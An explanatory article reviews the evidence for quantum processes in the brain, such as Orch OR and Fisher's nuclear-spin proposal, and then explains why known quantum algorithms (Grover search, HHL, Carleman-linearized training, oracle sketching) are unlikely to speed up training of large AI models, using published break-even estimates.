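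Ma and Wang explain that Hameroff and Penrose revised the theory in 2014 to use collapses every 10⁻⁷ seconds, which need about 10¹⁵ tubulins, or one in ten thousand of those in the brain. Coherence is more plausible over such a short time. But the theory now has to explain how ten million events per second produce experiences that last a few tenths of a second. Hameroff and Penrose suggest that slightly different vibrations combine into slower beats. The revision shortened the time between collapses 250,000-fold, and a theory that allows such large changes is difficult to refute by measuring times.

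Nobody has yet measured how long quantum coherence survives in an intact microtubule. *Dimensional convergence at the nanoscale* (Echternach, 2026) proposes doing so with very short laser pulses and predicts that coherence will last femtoseconds to picoseconds (at most around 10⁻¹² seconds). A picosecond would be longer than Tegmark's estimate, but it wouldn't obviously help Orch OR, because faster collapses require more tubulins. A collapse after one picosecond would require about 10²⁰ of them, ten times as many as the whole brain contains.

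### What the microtubule experiments measured

Supporters of Orch OR often cite anaesthetics, which remove consciousness and also bind to microtubules. Khan, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Microtubule-Stabilizer Epothilone B Delays Anesthetic-Induced Unconsciousness in Rats*, gave eight rats a drug that stabilises microtubules. They timed how long the rats took under isoflurane gas to lose the reflex that turns them back onto their feet. Seven of the eight took longer than before the drug, and the average increase was 69 seconds (p = 0.0016).

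The design has a serious weakness, because every session with the drug came after the sessions without it. Rats can become tolerant to isoflurane, and Khan and colleagues estimated that tolerance probably added at most 40 seconds. When they left out eight outlying sessions, the 95% confidence interval for the increase fell from 37–109 seconds to 13–43 seconds, almost entirely within the range that tolerance could explain. Four other rats that never had the drug also took 69 seconds longer after about 70 days of repeated anaesthesia than at the start, though the drug experiment was shorter.

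Ma and Wang report that a 2025 study of mice, using other microtubule drugs, broadly reproduced the effect. Microtubules may well play some part in anaesthesia, but they also help carry materials around the cell, so a drug that stabilises them could affect signals between neurons by ordinary chemistry, as Khan and colleagues acknowledge. Isoflurane also has other targets, including a protein that releases calcium inside cells, and explaining its effect on that protein doesn't require a quantum computer. *Isoflurane activates the type 1 ryanodine receptor to induce anesthesia in mice* describes mice in which one altered amino acid stops isoflurane from activating this protein and makes the mice resistant to the gas.

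Experiments with light come closer to testing for quantum effects. Tubulin contains tryptophan, an amino acid that absorbs ultraviolet light and re-emits some of it. *Ultraviolet Superradiance from Mega-Networks of Tryptophan in Biological Architectures* (Babcock, Montes-Cabrera and colleagues, 2024) measured this in protein purified from pig brains. Free tryptophan re-emitted 12.4% of the photons it absorbed, compared with 10.6% for tryptophan in single tubulin units and 17.6% in assembled microtubules. These results fit superradiance, a quantum effect in which many molecules share the energy of one photon and emit it together, faster than any of them would alone. The study didn't measure how fast the light came out, which would be a more direct test, and it only simulated larger structures such as bundles of microtubules. In one simulation, disorder comparable to the thermal energy at room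 temperature cut the strongest enhancement from about 3,600-fold to about 20-fold.

Wiest and Puniani (2025), in *Conscious active inference II*, call these results decisive evidence that microtubules support collective quantum effects at room temperature. Even if they are right, superradiance isn't computation. Describing a single packet of energy shared among *N* molecules takes only *N* amplitudes, whereas describing *N* qubits generally takes 2ᴺ. This is why Babcock and colleagues could simulate a structure with 112,320 tryptophans on a classical computer.

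Anaesthetics also reduce how far this energy travels. *Self-referential processing as the biological switch between classical and quantum functioning* describes an experiment in which the energy from absorbed light travelled 6.6 nanometres along microtubules without anaesthetic, 5.6 with etomidate and 5.8 with isoflurane. All three distances are much less than the width of a microtubule. Echternach, who is sympathetic to the quantum explanation, says it is still unclear whether the energy moved as a coherent quantum wave or hopped from molecule to molecule in the ordinary way.

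The boldest claim comes from a 2022 MRI study by Christian Kerskens and David López-Pérez. They reported signals in awake people that kept time with the heartbeat, and took them as a sign of entanglement in the brain. A critic replied that blood flow and the pulsing of the brain could produce similar signals. As of April 2026, Ma and Wang knew of no independent peer-reviewed replication.

### Fisher's nuclear spins

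The physicist Matthew Fisher instead asked which parts of a brain could protect a qubit for long enough to be useful. In *Quantum Cognition* (2015), he settled on the nuclei of phosphorus atoms, which behave like tiny magnets with two possible states. Most other nuclei in the body either aren't magnetic or, as *Quantum effects in the brain* (2019) explains, also respond to electric fields, which disturb them much faster. Engineers like phosphorus for similar reasons. *Spin quantum computing, spin quantum cognition* (2025) compares Fisher's idea with a well-known design for a quantum computer that uses phosphorus nuclei and reads them through nearby electrons.

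In Fisher's proposal, an enzyme splits a molecule containing two phosphorus atoms into a pair of phosphates whose nuclei are entangled. Phosphates then join with calcium to form Posner molecules, clusters that each contain six phosphorus atoms and shield their nuclei. Entangled clusters end up in different neurons. Whether two clusters bind to each other depends on the states of their nuclei, so the binding acts as a measurement. Bound clusters then fall apart and release calcium, which makes the neuron more likely to pass on a signal. Distant neurons could therefore fire in a correlated pattern.

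Fisher's proposal is more specific than Orch OR and easier to test, but nobody has directly observed entanglement in a Posner molecule. Fisher expected the entangled states to last for seconds or longer, while some later calculations give much shorter times. Ma and Wang describe an experiment on anaesthetised mice that compared calcium-40 with calcium-43, which has a magnetic nucleus that should disturb nearby nuclei. Both isotopes reversed the effect of removing calcium, with no significant difference between them. Isotopes of lithium and xenon seem to differ in their effects on animals, which is odd if only ordinary chemistry matters, but mechanisms that don't involve Posner molecules could explain this.

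It is also unclear how much computing the brain could do this way. *Quantum information in the Posner model of quantum cognition* (2017) works out what the molecules could do in principle, but sometimes assumes complete control over individual atoms, which a cell doesn't have. *Can biological quantum networks solve NP-hard problems?* (2019) concludes that the mechanism might change reaction rates in the brain but would hardly amount to quantum computing. Correlated firing also isn't much of an advantage by itself. Entanglement beats classical strategies in games where the players can't communicate, but neurons can send each other signals.

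### Pearce and the binding problem

Different groups of neurons respond to a ball's colour, shape and motion, yet a person sees one red ball rolling past. The philosopher David Pearce believes that only quantum coherence can bind these features into one experience. He also predicts that digital computers will never efficiently perform complex tasks that require such binding.

The prediction about tasks doesn't follow from the claim about experience. To act on a red ball, a system has to combine the ball's colour, shape and position correctly. A classical program can do that by storing all three in one record, or by using them together in one calculation. AI models on ordinary chips already describe complicated scenes with many objects of different colours in different positions. Pearce could reply that these systems do it inefficiently, or that they will fail at harder tasks, but he would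 need to name a task and explain why a unified experience helps with it.

It isn't clear that quantum physics explains the unity of experience either. Few people think that two entangled photons have a joint experience. Chalmers raised a similar objection to Penrose, asking why quantum processes in microtubules should produce consciousness any more than computation does. To explain the unity of experience, a quantum state would also have to spread across many neurons. Wiest and Puniani suggest that nerve fibres might guide light between neurons, an idea that Babcock and colleagues raise only as a "tantalizing possibility".

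Wiest and Puniani also argue that perception comes in separate moments, and that standard models of neurons, which change continuously, can't explain the jumps between them. But continuous systems often produce sudden steps when they cross a threshold, as voltages do in every digital computer.

### Would a quantum brain rule out other routes?

Even if Fisher is right and neurons compute with qubits, an AI might not need them. Brains also rely on calcium ions and fatty insulation, and nobody infers that AI needs those. Some quantum theories of the mind don't involve a quantum computer at all. *The importance of quantum decoherence in brain processes* (2000), a reply to Tegmark's paper of the same title, presents a theory in which thoughts influence the brain through quantum effects that decoherence leaves intact. Quantum computers don't use these effects.

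If the brain had qubits, the claim that AGI is infeasible on classical computers would be more plausible, since evolution might have found a speedup that those computers can't match. But defenders of the claim would still have to identify which mental ability uses the speedup, and that gets harder as AI on ordinary chips does more of the work that people do.

Penrose's theory is the exception. If intelligence really required non-computable physics, engineers would have to build a device that exploited the same physics.

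## Could quantum computers train large AI models faster?

Quantum computers probably couldn't train large AI models faster with any method known today. Some quantum speedups apply to many kinds of problem, but they are too small to make up for how slowly error-corrected qubits work. Larger speedups require conditions that large AI models don't meet.

A neural network is a long calculation with adjustable numbers, called weights or parameters. Today's largest networks have hundreds of billions or more. A training program runs the network on a batch of examples and calculates the loss, a score of how wrong its answers are. The program then calculates the gradient, a list of how much the loss would change if each weight changed slightly, and moves every weight a little in the direction that lowers the loss. It repeats these steps many thousands of times, a procedure called gradient descent.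 Training the 65-billion-parameter LLaMA model took about a million hours of GPU time, or 21 days on 2,048 chips, according to *A Realistic End-to-End Runtime Crossover Estimation for Quantum-Enhanced Training* (Wolf, Sakhnenko and colleagues, 2026).

### Grover's search

The most widely applicable quantum speedup comes from Grover's search algorithm. *A fast quantum mechanical algorithm for database search* (Grover, 1996) uses the example of a phone directory with N names in random order. A classical computer has to check the names one by one, which takes N/2 checks on average and N at worst. Grover's algorithm needs about (π/4)√N. For a million names, that is about 785 checks, compared with half a million on average for a classical computer. This is called a quadratic speedup because a task of N steps takes about √N.

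The algorithm works as follows:

1. Put the qubits into an equal superposition of all N entries, so that each has an amplitude of 1/√N.
2. Run the check on the whole superposition, in a way that flips the sign of the right entry's amplitude and leaves the others alone.
3. Reflect every amplitude about the average, so that one that was above the average by some amount is now below it by the same amount, and vice versa.
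4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 about (π/4)√N times, then measure.

With four entries, each amplitude starts at ½. Step 2 changes the right entry's amplitude to −½, which lowers the average to ¼. Reflecting ½ about ¼ gives 0, and reflecting −½ gives 1, so a measurement after one round is certain to find the right entry. In a longer list, each early round adds about 2/√N to the right entry's amplitude, so the number of rounds needed grows with √N. Extra rounds make the amplitude shrink again, so the program has to stop at the right time.

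Unless a quantum algorithm can use information about how a list is arranged, the number of checks it needs to find an entry must grow at least as fast as √N, where N is the length of the list. Bennett, Bernstein and colleagues proved this in *Strengths and Weaknesses of Quantum Computing* (1996), and Zalka showed in *Grover's quantum searching algorithm is optimal* (1997) that Grover's algorithm can't be improved by even one check. The proof of the √N limit compares a run on a list that contains the right entry with a run on a list that doesn't. A successful algorithm must end in clearly different states in the two cases. But the runs diverge only when a check touches the right entry, and then only in proportion to that entry's amplitude. Since the squared amplitudes add up to 1, the typical entry has an amplitude of 1/√N, so it takes around √N checks to separate the runs.

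Using Grover's algorithm to search for the best weights would be impractical. A network with only 1,000 weights, each either 0 or 1, has 2¹⁰⁰⁰ possible settings, and Grover's algorithm would need about 2⁵⁰⁰ checks. Gradient descent can handle billions of weights because it adjusts them in the direction given by the gradient instead of searching blindly. A quadratic speedup could therefore help only with some smaller part of the work, such as choosing among a limited number of designs or drawing random samples.

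### When does a quadratic speedup pay off?

Suppose a quantum computer makes 1,000 checks a second and an ordinary processor makes a billion. The processor needs N/10⁹ seconds to check every entry in a list of N entries, and the quantum computer needs (π/4)√N/1,000 seconds to search it. The processor is faster until the list reaches about 600 billion entries, when both machines take about 10 minutes. Beyond this problem size and running time, called the crossover point, the quantum computer is faster.

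But searches are easy to divide among processors. Against 100,000 of them, the quantum computer doesn't catch up until the list has about 6 × 10²¹ entries and the search takes about two years. Adding quantum computers helps less than adding processors, because Zalka also proved that *k* quantum computers finish a given search only √*k* times sooner. With 100 times as many of each, that two-year search would take the processors a week and the quantum computers a little over two months. *Asymptotic bounds on quantum partial search algorithm and its applications* (2026) describes a slightly better way to share the work.

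In practice, 1,000 checks a second is optimistic because error correction is slow. In *Focus beyond quadratic speedups for error-corrected quantum advantage*, Babbush, McClean and colleagues (2020) estimated the speed of a Toffoli gate, which quantum programs use for ordinary logic. The gate flips one bit if two others are both 1. In the surface code, a leading method of error correction, the machine can't apply this gate directly to protected qubits. It has to prepare special quantum states, purify them, and use one up for each gate. This takes about 165 rounds of error checking at a microsecond each, or roughly 170 microseconds. A few transistors can do a similar operation in well under a nanosecond. Counting both the hardware and the time it is busy, the quantum gate takes around ten billion times the resources.

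Babbush and colleagues then worked out when a quantum computer would break even. If the quantum method needs M checks and the classical one needs Mᵈ, the quantum computer breaks even after

$$T^* = \left(\frac{S\,t_Q^{\,d}}{t_C}\right)^{1/(d-1)}$$

Here $t_Q$ and $t_C$ are the times for one quantum and one classical check, and S is how much faster the classical side gets by using many processors. A quadratic speedup has d = 2, so the break-even time grows with the square of $t_Q$. Even a very simple check would probably need 100 Toffoli gates, which take 17 milliseconds, compared with 33 nanoseconds on one classical processor. At those speeds, the quantum computer breaks even with one processor after 2.4 hours and with 3,000 processors after about a year. The comparison with 3,000 processors is fair because the quantum computer would probably need thousands of them just to work out which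 errors had occurred.

They also considered a real optimization method, simulated annealing, which makes random changes and gradually becomes stricter about accepting ones that make things worse. For a problem with 512 variables, each quantum step takes 440 milliseconds and each classical step takes 7 nanoseconds. The break-even times depend heavily on the size of the speedup:

| Speedup | One processor | 1,000-fold parallel speedup | Million-fold parallel speedup |
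|---|---|---|---|
| Quadratic (d = 2) | 320 days | 880 years | 880,000 years |
| Cubic (d = 3) | 58 minutes | 1.3 days | 40 days |
| Quartic (d = 4) | 2.9 minutes | 29 minutes | 4.9 hours |

Only the quadratic speedup is known for this method, and the other rows are for comparison. Faster error correction would help a lot, because the runtime grows with the square of $t_Q$. If Toffoli gates were 100 times faster, 880 years would shrink to 32 days.

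Hoefler, Häner and Troyer (2023), in *Disentangling Hype from Practicality*, reached the same conclusion by comparing a single classical chip with a hypothetical quantum computer far better than any that exists. The quantum computer has 10,000 logical qubits that can all operate at once, and each operation takes 10 microseconds. It would perform 10,500 16-bit multiplications a second, while an Nvidia A100 GPU performs 195 trillion. For a quantum algorithm with a quadratic speedup to overtake the GPU within two weeks, each check could contain only a fifth of one multiplication. A cubic speedup would allow 45,800 multiplications per check, and a quartic speedup 2.8 million.

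Even the last figure is small for AI. A network that uses a billion weights needs about a billion multiplications to produce one answer, and a useful check of its quality would require many answers. Hoefler and colleagues therefore list many quantum approaches to training among the likely dead ends. Their estimate is less unfavorable to quantum computers if the classical chip can't do the multiplications in parallel, but neural networks are among the easiest calculations to run in parallel, which is why they run on GPUs.

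The hypothetical quantum computer would also read data slowly, at a billion bits a second, which is ten thousand times slower than the GPU. Reading a terabyte of training examples would take it more than two hours, and a Grover-style search would have to read them again in every round. Hoefler and colleagues therefore recommend quantum computers for problems with little data and a lot of calculation, whereas training a large model involves a lot of both.

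### Have later estimates been kinder?

Estimates for quadratic speedups haven't improved much. *Kardashev scale Quantum Computing for Bitcoin Mining* (2026) describes later studies that also found such speedups impractical for search and for attacks on lattice encryption. It concludes that ordinary hardware would outperform quantum computers at Bitcoin mining too. Progress has come mainly from finding larger speedups.

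Omanakuttan, He and colleagues (2025), in *Threshold for Fault-tolerant Quantum Advantage with the Quantum Approximate Optimization Algorithm*, studied random 8-SAT. The task is to set each variable to true or false so that tens of thousands of conditions, each involving eight variables, are all satisfied. Their formulas imply roughly a quartic speedup over the best classical program they tested. They estimate that a quantum computer with 74 million physical qubits would match that program on problems with 179 variables, which would take 15 hours to solve. They limited the classical program to 46 processor cores so that it would use no more electricity than the quantum computer's error correction. Assuming more optimistic quantum hardware, they estimate that the quantum computer would match even a supercomputer with 725,760 cores on problems that take 2.9 hours.

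*Practical advantage beyond the quadratic speedup limit with fully-quantum walks* (Incudini and Mazzola, 2026) reports an even bigger change for the task of drawing random samples from a system of interacting magnets. Each magnet points up or down, and low-energy arrangements are the most likely. The usual quantum method gives a quadratic speedup and would have to run for about 1,000 years before overtaking a classical chip. In the new method, the quantum computer also proposes the next arrangement to try, which raises the speedup to about the sixth power and cuts that time to less than a day. Incudini and Mazzola measured the scaling on systems of at most ten magnets and extrapolated, so the estimate could change a good deal. Boltzmann machines, an older type of neural network, need this kind of sampling during training, but today's language models don't.

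Some quantum speedups, such as those in simulating quantum physics, are large enough to survive error correction. *Quantum-classical crossover in fault-tolerant quantum dynamics simulation* (2026) estimates that a quantum computer with 370,000 physical qubits could do in about two hours a calculation that would take a classical computer about 100 years. A comparable advantage in training would need an exponential speedup, in which the quantum computer's running time grows with a power of the logarithm of the problem's size, while the classical computer's grows with a power of the size itself.

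### An exponential speedup with conditions

The main hope for an exponential speedup in machine learning is HHL, named after its inventors. Harrow, Hassidim and Lloyd (2008), in *Quantum algorithm for linear systems of equations*, considered problems of the form

$$Ax = b$$

where A is a known table of n × n numbers, b is a known list of n numbers, and x is the unknown list. Such equations come up throughout science and engineering. Just writing down x takes a classical computer n steps, but a quantum computer can hold n numbers in the amplitudes of log₂ n qubits.

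HHL uses the special directions that A stretches or shrinks without turning. If b is a mixture of these directions, solving the equations means dividing each part of the mixture by its stretch factor. For example, if A stretches one direction by 2 and another by 4, and b contains one unit of each, then x contains half a unit of the first and a quarter of the second. No one has to work out the directions in advance. The quantum computer loads b into its amplitudes and applies the operation $e^{-iAt}$, which changes each part of the mixture at a rate set by its stretch factor. It records these rates in extra qubits, uses them to adjust the amplitudes, and then reverses the recording, which leaves amplitudes proportional to x.

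The running time grows roughly as log(n) · κs/ε, where κ and s describe A and ε is the allowed error. Aaronson's *Quantum Machine Learning Algorithms* explains four conditions a problem must meet to keep the exponential speedup.

First, the computer must be able to load b quickly. This may require quantum random access memory (QRAM), proposed hardware that would let a quantum computer read stored data in superposition. Even with QRAM, loading is slow if a few numbers in b are far larger than the rest, unless the memory also stores extra information about them. The QRAM must also be passive, without a small processor for each stored number, because those processors could solve the equations about as fast without a quantum computer. Hoefler and colleagues add that a large QRAM would need error correction, which would slow it down. If b follows a simple formula, though, the quantum computer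 can generate it without a QRAM.

The second condition is that the computer can apply $e^{-iAt}$ quickly. It can do this if A is sparse, meaning each row has at most a small number *s* of nonzero entries, and if it can find those entries easily. The third concerns the condition number κ, which is the ratio of A's largest stretch factor to its smallest. When κ is large, tiny errors in b can cause big errors in x, and the quantum computer has to run longer to control them.

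The fourth condition is about readout, getting an ordinary answer out of the quantum state. Measuring the state gives only a random position in the list x, and positions with larger entries are more likely to come up. A user can estimate some overall property of x this way, which is all Harrow and colleagues promised, but finding one particular entry generally takes about n runs.

A problem that meets all four conditions may also be easy for a classical computer. Aaronson gives the example of a quantum method for deciding which of two groups a data point belongs to. The data must be fairly uniform to load quickly, but a classical program can then estimate the answer by random sampling and be at most quadratically slower. Finding classical replacements of this kind is called dequantization. HHL must still have some use if quantum computers do, because any quantum calculation, including Shor's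 factoring algorithm, can be written as a set of equations for HHL to solve, but such equations look nothing like those in machine learning. More than a decade later, *Hybrid Quantum Neural Networks* (2026) still lists loading, conditioning and limited readout as the assumptions behind these speedups.

*Towards identifying possible fault-tolerant advantage of quantum linear system algorithms* (Tu, Dubynskyi and colleagues, 2025) estimates that HHL would begin to outperform classical methods on systems with between 2³³ and 2⁴⁸ unknowns (about nine billion to 280 trillion), with a running time of around ten days. The estimate excludes the resources needed to move data in and out, which are the subject of two of Aaronson's four conditions.

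### Turning training into a set of linear equations

HHL doesn't apply directly to training, because gradient descent isn't linear. The change in each weight usually depends on products and powers of the weights. *Towards provably efficient quantum algorithms for large-scale machine-learning models* (Liu, Liu et al., 2023) addresses this with Carleman linearization, which treats each product of weights as a new variable.

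Take a single weight, *u*, that changes at each step according to the rule

$$u_{\text{next}} = 0.9u + 0.1u^2$$

The u² term makes this rule nonlinear. But if v stands for u², the rule becomes 0.9u + 0.1v, which is linear. Now v needs its own rule. Squaring the first rule gives 0.81u² + 0.18u³ + 0.01u⁴, so u³ and u⁴ must become variables too, and their rules contain still higher powers. The list never ends, so the program has to cut it off somewhere. Dropping the high powers does little harm if u is 0.1 and shrinking, but if u is growing, the error soon dominates the result.

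A network with *d* weights has about d² products of two weights and d³ products of three. If the list stops at products of three, a network of only 1,000 weights needs about a billion variables. The scheme then writes 100 training steps as one set of equations with about 100 billion unknowns. Each block of equations gives the variables at one step in terms of those at the step before. HHL can hold the unknowns in 37 qubits, not counting extra working qubits, and solves for all the steps at once.

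Liu and colleagues proved that the quantum running time grows only with powers of log d and in proportion to the number of steps, or to its square under weaker assumptions. Their result requires three conditions. The learning rate, which sets the size of each step, must be small. The network must be sparse, with most weights set to zero and only a few terms in each weight's update rule. Training must also be dissipative, meaning that small errors shrink over time. This is roughly true where the loss curves upwards in every direction, like the inside of a bowl.

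They propose training a network on classical computers first, deleting most of its weights, and loading the rest into a quantum computer for further training. To see whether the conditions are realistic, they used classical computers to study image-recognition networks. In one network, they kept the largest 10% of the 7 million weights, and their estimate of the linearization error fell at first and then grew exponentially. They therefore suggest reading out the weights every 100 steps and loading them again, which resets the error but loses some accuracy. For a network with 103 million weights, they had only enough computing power to check the curvature of the loss.

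The proof compares the quantum method with particular classical algorithms, and Liu and colleagues say it doesn't rule out a better classical way to train the same network. They also assume the update rule is available as an explicit formula, which may not be true of complicated networks.

### What the whole job would cost

Wolf and colleagues, at the Fraunhofer Institute for Cognitive Systems and two Munich universities, estimated running times for Liu and colleagues' scheme. They considered 100 training steps of an image-recognition network and added the sources of running time in three stages. The most favourable case in their main comparison has 100 nonzero weights, however large the network is.

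The first level of comparison covers only the solvers, HHL and a standard classical method, which both solve the equations that Carleman linearization produces. The classical solver's time grows with d³ and the quantum solver's only with log d, and the quantum solver becomes faster at about 1,000 parameters. With 1,000 or 10,000 nonzero weights, it is faster even for the smallest network that could contain them.

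The calculation takes about 10⁹ seconds, or 30 years, even for this seemingly small network. The classical method is slow too, because it has to solve for 100 billion unknowns that ordinary training never uses. By Wolf and colleagues' formula, ordinary gradient descent would finish the same 100 steps in about three minutes on the same slow processor.

The second level adds the time needed to load the data and read out the result. Each measurement destroys the quantum state, so the computer must solve the equations again for every reading. Finding which weights are nonzero takes a few hundred runs. Measuring *r* weights to within an error ε takes about r³/ε² more runs, or ten billion for 100 weights and an error of 0.01. The crossover moves to about a million parameters and 10¹⁹ seconds, more than 20 times the age of the universe. For 10,000 nonzero weights, it moves to 100 million parameters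 and 10²⁹ seconds.

At the third level, Wolf and colleagues include the computation needed to set up the equations and compare the whole process with ordinary gradient descent. The crossover is now at about 10²¹ parameters, a billion times as many as a trillion-parameter model has. Storing them at one byte each would take a billion one-terabyte drives. The running time is over 10¹⁹ seconds according to the paper's summary and over 10²⁰ seconds, or three trillion years, according to its detailed results.

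| Level | Quantum costs included | Classical rival | Crossover size (parameters) | Crossover time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I | Solving the equations | Classical solver for the same equations | About 10³ | About 10⁹ seconds |
| II | Also loading and readout | Classical solver for the same equations | About 10⁶ | About 10¹⁹ seconds |
| III | Also calculating the gradient | Ordinary gradient descent | About 10²¹ | Over 10¹⁹ seconds |

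The third level also removes the exponential speedup. HHL can't solve the equations until something supplies the numbers in them, and these come from the gradient and further derivatives of the loss. In this scheme, a classical computer calculates the gradient, which takes time proportional to the number of weights. The total quantum cost therefore grows as

$$d + r^5\log d$$

while ordinary training grows as d. For a large enough network, the first term dominates, and doubling the number of weights doubles the time for both methods. Some advantage remains, because the quantum method calculates one gradient for every 100 steps and ordinary training calculates 100. But this limits the speedup to about 100-fold, no matter how large the network gets. The true limit may be lower, since Wolf and colleagues charge nothing for the higher derivatives and a network with d weights has d² second derivatives.

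A network with only 100 nonzero weights would also be of little use. When the researchers let the number of nonzero weights grow slowly with the size of the network, for example as log d, the crossovers were somewhat more favourable. When they kept 10% of the weights, as Liu and colleagues did in their tests, there was no crossover at the second or third level. A crossover at the third level requires the number of nonzero weights to grow more slowly than the fifth root of the network's size, which is about 250 for a size of one trillion.

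### Are the estimates fair to quantum computers?

Several of the assumptions favor the quantum computer too much. Wolf and colleagues, following Tu and colleagues, assume that each of the most resource-intensive quantum gates takes 10 nanoseconds. Hoefler and colleagues assume 10 microseconds, a thousand times longer, even for their optimistic machine. The classical computer in the comparison does only a billion operations a second. An A100 chip can do up to 195 trillion, though with less precise numbers, and large training runs use thousands of such chips. A faster classical computer would push the crossover to even larger networks.

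Wolf and colleagues also leave out runs in which HHL fails or the measurement lands on the wrong training step. They assume that the loss function curves upwards in every direction, an assumption they call unnatural for typical networks. The quantum method returns 100 weights, while ordinary training returns all of them, so the resulting networks may not be equally good.

Other assumptions count against quantum computers. The most important is the choice of solver, an older version of HHL whose running time grows with κ²/ε². Childs, Kothari and Somma showed in *Quantum algorithm for systems of linear equations with exponentially improved dependence* (2015) how to make the time grow with a power of log(1/ε) instead of 1/ε. The running time of the solver Liu and colleagues had in mind grows roughly as κ log(1/ε). Wolf and colleagues used the older solver because nobody had published a full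 estimate for the newer one that included error correction. With their values of κ = 202 and ε = 0.01, the newer formula is smaller by a factor of about 400,000, ignoring constants.

Better readout could help too, since the number of runs might in theory grow only in proportion to the number of weights, which would cut it from ten billion to around a million. Together, the two improvements would reduce 10²⁰ seconds to something like a thousand years. Using 10-microsecond gates instead of 10-nanosecond ones would raise that to about a million years. By this rough arithmetic, the older solver probably isn't the main reason for the poor result.

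Parallel computing could shorten both quantum and classical training. The repeated quantum runs don't depend on one another, so in principle a million quantum computers could share them. Classical training already runs in parallel on thousands of chips.

None of these improvements avoids the work of calculating the gradient. Avoiding it would require a description of the network's update rule compact enough for the quantum computer to generate the numbers itself as it needed them. Wolf and colleagues suggest that repeated patterns or symmetries in a network might allow such a description, but they know of none for ordinary dense networks.

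## Can quantum computers learn from ordinary data with less memory?

In theory, a small quantum computer can learn some things from ordinary data with exponentially less memory than a classical computer would need. Researchers proved this in April 2026 for a few standard tasks, such as sorting film reviews into positive and negative. But the proof doesn't cover the neural networks behind today's AI, and a classical computer with enough memory to store the data would probably finish sooner.

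### How a student removed a quantum speedup

Earlier hopes for quantum machine learning were mostly about speed, and one of the best candidates was a method for recommending products. An online shop can keep a table with a row for each customer and a column for each product. Most of the table is blank, but customers tend to fall into a small number of types, *k*, so mixing a few typical rows in different proportions approximates the whole table. According to *A brief history of quantum vs classical computational advantage* (2024), Iordanis Kerenidis and Anupam Prakash presented a quantum algorithm on 29 March 2016 that finds a good recommendation in time that grows with a power of *k* but only with the logarithm of the table's size. The best classical methods took time that grew with the number of customers and products. Kerenidis and Prakash also worked out how to load the data, which most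 quantum machine-learning papers had assumed was possible.

Ewin Tang tried to prove that no classical algorithm could do as well as the quantum one, and instead found one that almost could. Tang was 18 and had just finished a bachelor's degree, according to Aaronson's blog post *Customers who liked this quantum recommendation engine might also like its dequantization*. *A quantum-inspired classical algorithm for recommendation systems* (Tang, 2018) starts from how the quantum algorithm loads its data. The algorithm needs each row of the table as a quantum state in which larger entries have larger amplitudes. To prepare these states quickly, Kerenidis and Prakash store the table in a tree that keeps running totals of the squared entries. Tang noticed that a classical program can use the same tree to pick entries at random, with larger ones more likely. Measuring the quantum state would give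 the same kind of sample.

Such samples are surprisingly useful. Tang (2019), in *An overview of quantum-inspired classical sampling*, uses them to estimate the inner product of two long lists, x₁y₁ + x₂y₂ + …, which is a basic step in most machine learning. The program picks position *i* with probability $x_i^2/\|x\|^2$, where $\|x\|^2$ is the sum of the squared entries of *x*, and then calculates

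$$\frac{y_i\,\|x\|^2}{x_i}$$

The average of this number over many picks approaches the inner product. For example, if x = (3, 4) and y = (2, 1), the inner product is 10. The program gets 16.67 with probability 9/25 and 6.25 with probability 16/25, which average to 10. The number of picks needed depends on the accuracy required relative to the magnitudes of the two lists, not on how many entries they have.

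Tang's algorithm uses this and similar tricks to find a few representative rows and combine them. It is only polynomially slower than the quantum algorithm, so the exponential speedup is gone. It isn't practical, though. The bound on its running time grows with the twelfth power of *k*, and the algorithm assumes that the shop already knows a constant fraction of everyone's preferences. Tang also found that researchers had known the hard part of the classical method for 15 to 20 years without noticing that it could produce recommendations.

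Researchers soon dequantized similar algorithms for clustering, for some kinds of linear equations, and for principal component analysis, which finds the direction in which data varies most. Tang's rule of thumb is that a linear algebra problem can probably be dequantized if only a few dimensions of the data matter. Some problems in which many dimensions matter have not been dequantized, and HHL, the quantum algorithm for linear equations, may still have an exponential advantage on these if its conditions on loading and readout are met.

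### How much of the speedup is left?

Since quadratic speedups are too small to make up for slow error correction, it matters how much slower the dequantized algorithms are. Chakrabarti, Herman and colleagues (2026), in *The Quartic Gap Between Quantum and Dequantized Algorithms for Linear Algebra*, settled this for several common tasks. Both kinds of algorithm make a number of queries (look-ups in the data) that depends on

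$$\rho = \frac{\|A\|_F}{\|A\|}$$

where A is the table of data, $\|A\|_F$ is the square root of the sum of its squared entries, and $\|A\|$ is the most that A can stretch any list of numbers. Roughly speaking, ρ² counts the directions that A stretches by a substantial amount. For well-conditioned linear equations, the quantum algorithms make about ρ queries and the best classical ones about ρ⁴. If ρ is 100, that means 100 queries against 100 million.

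Researchers had already brought the classical figure down from ρ⁶. If they had reached ρ², only a quadratic speedup would have remained, but Chakrabarti and colleagues at JPMorganChase proved that ρ⁴ is the limit, apart from a logarithmic factor. GPT-6.1 Sol, an OpenAI model, found the main proof. The proof uses tables in which many entries have a known size but an unknown sign. Picking out the large entries doesn't help determine the signs, so a classical algorithm has to look them up one at a time, and the answer depends on faint patterns across all of them. A quantum computer can apply all the signs to a superposition in one query and use interference to bring out the patterns.

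A fourth-power speedup might outweigh the overhead of error correction, but this one applies to the worst case and requires a QRAM that already holds the data. The tables in the proof have only about ρ⁴ entries, so filling the QRAM takes about as many steps as the classical algorithm makes queries. The quantum computer would be faster overall only if it reused the stored table for many different problems.

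### Building a query from a stream of samples

Zhao, Zlokapa and colleagues (2026) avoid QRAM in *Exponential quantum advantage in processing massive classical data*. Their method, quantum oracle sketching, processes the data one sample at a time and stores none of it. An oracle is an operation that looks up data for a whole superposition at once. Grover's search uses one to flip the sign of only the correct entry's amplitude.

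In the simplest case, the data is a table of N entries, each of which is 0 or 1, and the oracle should flip the sign of every amplitude whose entry is 1. The computer never sees the whole table. It receives random samples, each consisting of a position and the entry there, and does the following:

1. Fix the total number of samples, M, in advance.
2. If a sample's entry is 1, rotate the amplitude for that position by a small angle, πN/M. If the entry is 0, do nothing.
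3. Discard the sample and wait for the next one.
4. Stop after M samples. Each position has come up about M/N times, so the amplitudes for the 1s have each turned through about π, or half a turn.

An amplitude is a complex number, which can be drawn as an arrow. Half a turn reverses the arrow, which multiplies the amplitude by −1, as the oracle should. With 1,000 entries and a million samples, each rotation is 0.18 degrees and each position comes up about 1,000 times, for a total of about 180 degrees. Some positions come up slightly more often than others, so the total angles are typically off by about 6 degrees.

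A stream of random operations usually acts like noise and destroys a superposition. For random rotations in general, the error after M samples is around N²/M, so a single query would take about N² samples and any advantage would be lost. Zhao and colleagues reduce the error to about N/M by making each rotation change the amplitude at only one position, which stops errors at different positions from compounding.

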